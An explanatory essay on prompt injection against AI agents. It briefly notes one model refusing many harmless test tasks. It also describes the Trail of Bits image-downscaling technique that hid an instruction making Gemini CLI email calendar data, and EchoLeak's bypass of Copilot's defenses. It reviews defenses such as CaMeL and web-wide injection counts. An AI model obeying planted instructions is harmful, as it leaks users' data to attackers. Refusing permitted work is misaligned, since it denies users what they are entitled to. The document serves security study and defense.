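Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's rules outweigh anything in a retrieved page. *ASIDE* (2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the model by rotating the list of numbers that represents each data token by 90 degrees. The word "delete" in a document then starts out with different numbers than it would in an instruction. In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, this made direct and indirect prompt injection succeed less often without any safety training, and the models remained as useful as before. The work covers only single exchanges, and the rotation doesn't stop a document's words from influencing the answer.

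Brodt and colleagues rate filters as easy to install but hard to maintain, because new attacks keep appearing. They say ranking instructions requires retraining but less upkeep, and that both methods only make an attack less likely to succeed. They class separating instructions from data, including with rotations like ASIDE's, as real prevention that greatly reduces usability. Both judgments seem wrong for ASIDE, which reduced attacks without eliminating them and lost little usefulness in its tests.

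Attackers who adapt to a filter often defeat it, so *ResumeShield* includes inputs designed to beat its own filter. This is a fairer test than a fixed list of old attacks. Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, calls 99% protection "a failing grade" because an attacker will keep trying until something works. That is the right standard for anyone promising safety, but for a company that will use an assistant anyway, cutting the share of attacks that succeed from 50% to 1% is still a large improvement.

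### A claim about present designs

In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, written for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2025) says testing has "proven" that eliminating prompt injection is "a lost cause". Testing can prove that particular defenses failed, but not that every future defense will fail.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) contains the most rigorous impossibility result, with a proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The result concerns filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. Suppose every prompt has a danger score, and anything below 5 is safe. A filter that leaves safe prompts alone must leave prompts scoring 4.9, 4.99 and 4.999 unchanged. If similar prompts must also receive similar rewrites, the filter has to leave some prompt scoring exactly 5 unchanged, even though that prompt does not count as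 safe.

The proof is correct, but it covers only some defenses. A filter that blocks suspicious prompts breaks the rule that similar prompts get similar rewrites, and Bhatt and colleagues say their result doesn't rule out such filters, better training or new model designs. A prompt exactly on the line between safe and unsafe may also do little harm. To show that clearly unsafe prompts get through, they must also assume that danger rises steeply enough near the line.

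The claim that images and audio "cannot be sanitized" is therefore unproved in general and false for some narrow tasks. Suppose an accounts department needs only the total from a photographed invoice. A model with no access to other tools reads the picture, and an ordinary program passes on its answer only if it is a number, such as 418.50. An instruction to email the payroll file then can't reach the next system. A hidden instruction could still make the model report a false total, but the department can check the total against the order. OWASP gives similar advice for web forms, where converting input to a number or a date prevents it from containing a command.

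An assistant that has to understand whatever strangers send it can't discard so much of its input. The claim is well supported for current assistants of this kind. Filters and training can make attacks much rarer, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterized query gives a database.

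## Attacks on products in use and the case for limiting what agents may do

Resizing a picture can weaken a calculated attack, but it can also expose the model to a hidden instruction. Many AI products shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits described a way to hide an instruction in a picture so that it appears only in the shrunken version. The user sees a harmless picture, while the model receives the instruction.

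Suppose a product shrinks a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256, so that each block of 16 pixels becomes one. The crudest method keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, so the model sees only 6.25% of the original pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can make them black and leave their neighbors white. At full size the patch is about 94% white and looks pale gray at most to a person, but the model receives solid black. If the attacker does this only along the strokes of letters, a sentence appears in the smaller picture.

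Other methods blend neighboring pixels. Bicubic interpolation, a common one, gives some pixels more weight than others. If all 16 had equal weight, the model would get the same pale gray that the user sees, and the trick would fail. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how to exploit the unequal weights in a picture with large dark areas. Brightening the pixels with the most weight in those areas turns the background red when the picture shrinks, while the letters stay black and become readable.

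The researchers gave a product test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles, then studied the distortions to work out which method it used. They didn't need the model's weights, which the attack Markstedter cited had required.

Their most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line program for giving tasks to Google's Gemini models. They connected it to Zapier, a service that lets an AI system act in other applications, and kept the default configuration, which approved every action without asking the user. When the user uploaded the picture, the hidden text made the model email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

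The method also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI.

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least show users the image that the model will receive. A preview doesn't help if an agent is working through a mailbox with nobody watching. The firm considers it more important that text in an image never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit approval. This requirement would have stopped the calendar theft no matter how the attacker had hidden the instruction. It may matter for audio too, since the abstract of a later talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (Black Hat Europe, 2025), lists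 audio conversion among the processing steps that an attacker could exploit.

### An email that needed no click

Markstedter had warned about agents that process malicious email on their own. The closest real case so far is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers questions by looking up a worker's emails and files, so a stranger's message can end up in its input during ordinary work. Researchers at Aim Labs found that a single email could make Copilot leak whatever other data was in its input, without the victim clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the researchers told Microsoft in January 2025, and the company finished its patch in May.

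Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the attack got past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and the removal of links from Copilot's answers. The attack sent the stolen data out inside a web address, much like the attack on Bing that Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

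EchoLeak bears out Markstedter's point about email but not the one about images and audio, because the instructions were ordinary text.

### What people have planted on the web

Trail of Bits and Aim Labs were looking for flaws to report. There is less evidence of criminals using prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* covers two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would find them, and put instructions in parts of the page that people don't see.

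In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Its researchers looked for typical phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and checked the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries and requests to leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data and others to delete a user's files, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so the base may be very small.

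Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, had been more pessimistic a month earlier, writing that attackers were actively weaponizing the technique. Its dozen main examples include an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal and another to output the word "cabbage" five million times. In its wider data, the most common aim was producing irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by destroying data, at 14.2%. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so a hidden comment telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

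Sewani describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The $5,000 PayPal instruction is among them, so the two companies' collections overlap. Sewani classes another case as attempted theft of an API key, a kind of password for software. But the same comment includes an instruction not to "spit out the flag", and players hunt for flags in hacking competitions, so the page may well be a puzzle. A third case is an instruction to mention cows in AI summaries. None of the three companies identifies a victim.

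Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang made a fuller count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two specialist search engines and confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 were meant to extract data, and nine of those targeted only the model's standing instructions. More than 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots. They also ran 5,200 tests on 13 models that were summarizing web pages. The models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, with the highest rates among smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

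Almost all of these attacks used text, and none of the published examples used sound. The closest to an image attack appeared on a scam page selling military glasses, where the page's owner was trying to get past an AI ad checker. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, including a script that drew the instruction as a picture, which some AI systems can read with text recognition. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working ad checker.

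These counts don't establish that image attacks are rare. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and colleagues all found their candidates by searching text for known phrases, so they would have missed words inside a photo and adversarial perturbations. They also searched public websites, so they would have missed any file or message an attacker emailed to a company, such as the EchoLeak email.

### Access, strangers and a way out

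Even if some prompt injections succeed, a company can limit what attackers do with them. Markstedter called for rethinking identity and access management and for protecting model data, which is in line with this approach.

Joseph Carson, chief security scientist at Delinea, which sells access-control tools, is one of the few researchers who have answered Markstedter by name. In SC Media's *Observations from Black Hat 2023* (2023), he described an agent as one more identity that needs permissions, and asked whether companies should apply least privilege to it. He concluded that an agent should get only "the minimum dataset needed to make the best predictions". That wording suits a system that makes predictions, but an agent also takes actions, and limiting those matters at least as much as limiting its data. An assistant that summarizes a manager's email doesn't need access to the payroll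 folder or permission to send anything outside the company. Without those permissions, it can't leak the payroll file even if it follows the hidden instruction in the fake invoice.

Least privilege helps less when the job itself requires dangerous permissions. An assistant that answers customers has to read messages from strangers, look up orders and write back. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and some way to send information out. Willison (2025) applied the term to EchoLeak, where Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them prevents data theft, which gives a company a simple test to run before it connects an agent. The test doesn't cover other harms, because an agent that can't send data out can still delete files or give its user a false answer.

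In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper of the same name by 11 researchers from IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. They propose deliberately limiting agents so that they can't take on arbitrary tasks, and accept that this will make them less useful. NVIDIA similarly advises developers to assume prompt injection and limit an agent's autonomy. Product teams have adopted some of this outlook. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

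### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, restricts an agent more precisely. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant's work between two models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains CaMeL using the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

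The first model, the planner, sees this request but never sees the email. It writes a short program, roughly as follows:

```
message = latest_email()
address = reader("What is Bob's address?", message)
send_reminder(address)
```

The second model, the reader, processes the email when the program calls it. The reader has no tools, and the program accepts only an email address from it. An order in the email to forward the payroll file has no effect, because no step in the program forwards files.

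The attacker can still try to make the reader return a different address, which was the weakness in Willison's version. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its origin. The address came from an email, so the system treats it as untrusted and checks it against rules. It sends the reminder if the address belongs to a known contact, and otherwise it can ask the user.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

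The loss in performance was larger in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which used a benchmark where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had not turned on any rules about where data could go, and such rules might well lower the success rate further.

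They also found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetches the details from a database in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The coordinating agent copies the summary, including the instruction, into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the details to the attacker.

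Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeping anything from a tool out of the instruction channel. This is close to a parameterized query, and it works between agents because a program controls what passes from one to the next. In their tests, the fix reduced the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero.

Other weaknesses remain. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and people who see too many approval requests start to approve everything, as CaMeL's designers concede. CaMeL also trusts what the user types, so a hidden instruction in text that a user copies from a website into the request would reach the planner. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends a simpler language for the planner's programs, since CaMeL's version of Python makes it hard to verify where information can flow. Even blocked actions can reveal information.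 In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker who sees the full details of a refused request can learn about the user's private notes, but learns nothing about them from seeing only which tool the system refused to use.

### When the reader misreads

CaMeL limits the actions an agent can take and, with suitable rules, where data can go, but it can't ensure that the reader correctly reports what is in an image. Suppose an invoice is for 418.50 and an altered image makes the reader return 4,185.00. If the planner's program pays whatever the reader returns, it pays the wrong amount. A rule could require approval for every figure that comes from a stranger's file, but CaMeL can't detect that this one is false.

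*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a long program in advance with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice the agent has to dismiss. An attacker can't add a step to the program but can influence which branch it follows. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. In a second attack, they altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the model reading the screen gave the wrong place to click. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, or asking a second model to check, didn't reliably stop these attacks.

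The design also reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete. Foerster and colleagues say it retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, a figure based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the protection. The protected agent completed 62 of them when given five attempts at each, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt. Five attempts would be a poor substitute for one reliable attempt if the task were to send an email or pay a bill.

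### Is stealing data through an agent trivial?

According to Crouse's report, Markstedter predicted that getting at a company's data through its agents would become trivial. The Gemini CLI demonstration comes close to this. Once the researchers had made the picture, the user only had to upload it, because the settings automatically approved everything that followed. EchoLeak required much less of the victim, but it was much harder for the attackers, who had to get past several of Microsoft's defenses.

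Newer models are also harder to fool with ordinary text. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 tests without CaMeL on each of their five models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. They succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But a low rate can have causes other than good defenses. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite succeeded only 2.1% of the time, perhaps because the model was too weak to carry out many of the attackers' instructions. It completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks. Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, possibly because it recognized a security test.

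The injections were text in the results of tools such as email and web search, so the rates can't be applied to pictures, recordings or screens. The rates also come from a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero doesn't mean it is immune, because in a larger study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

"Trivial" is therefore too strong a word for attacks on a well-defended product with a recent model, at least when the attack is in text, but it fairly describes attacks on an agent that has broad access and approves its own actions. Markstedter based her prediction on access, which still determines how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. If the 1.5% rate held outside the laboratory, an attacker who sent one email to each of 1,000 companies could expect about 15 successes. The attacker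 would gain nothing from an agent that could only read a public calendar, but could get all of a company's files if its agent had access to them.
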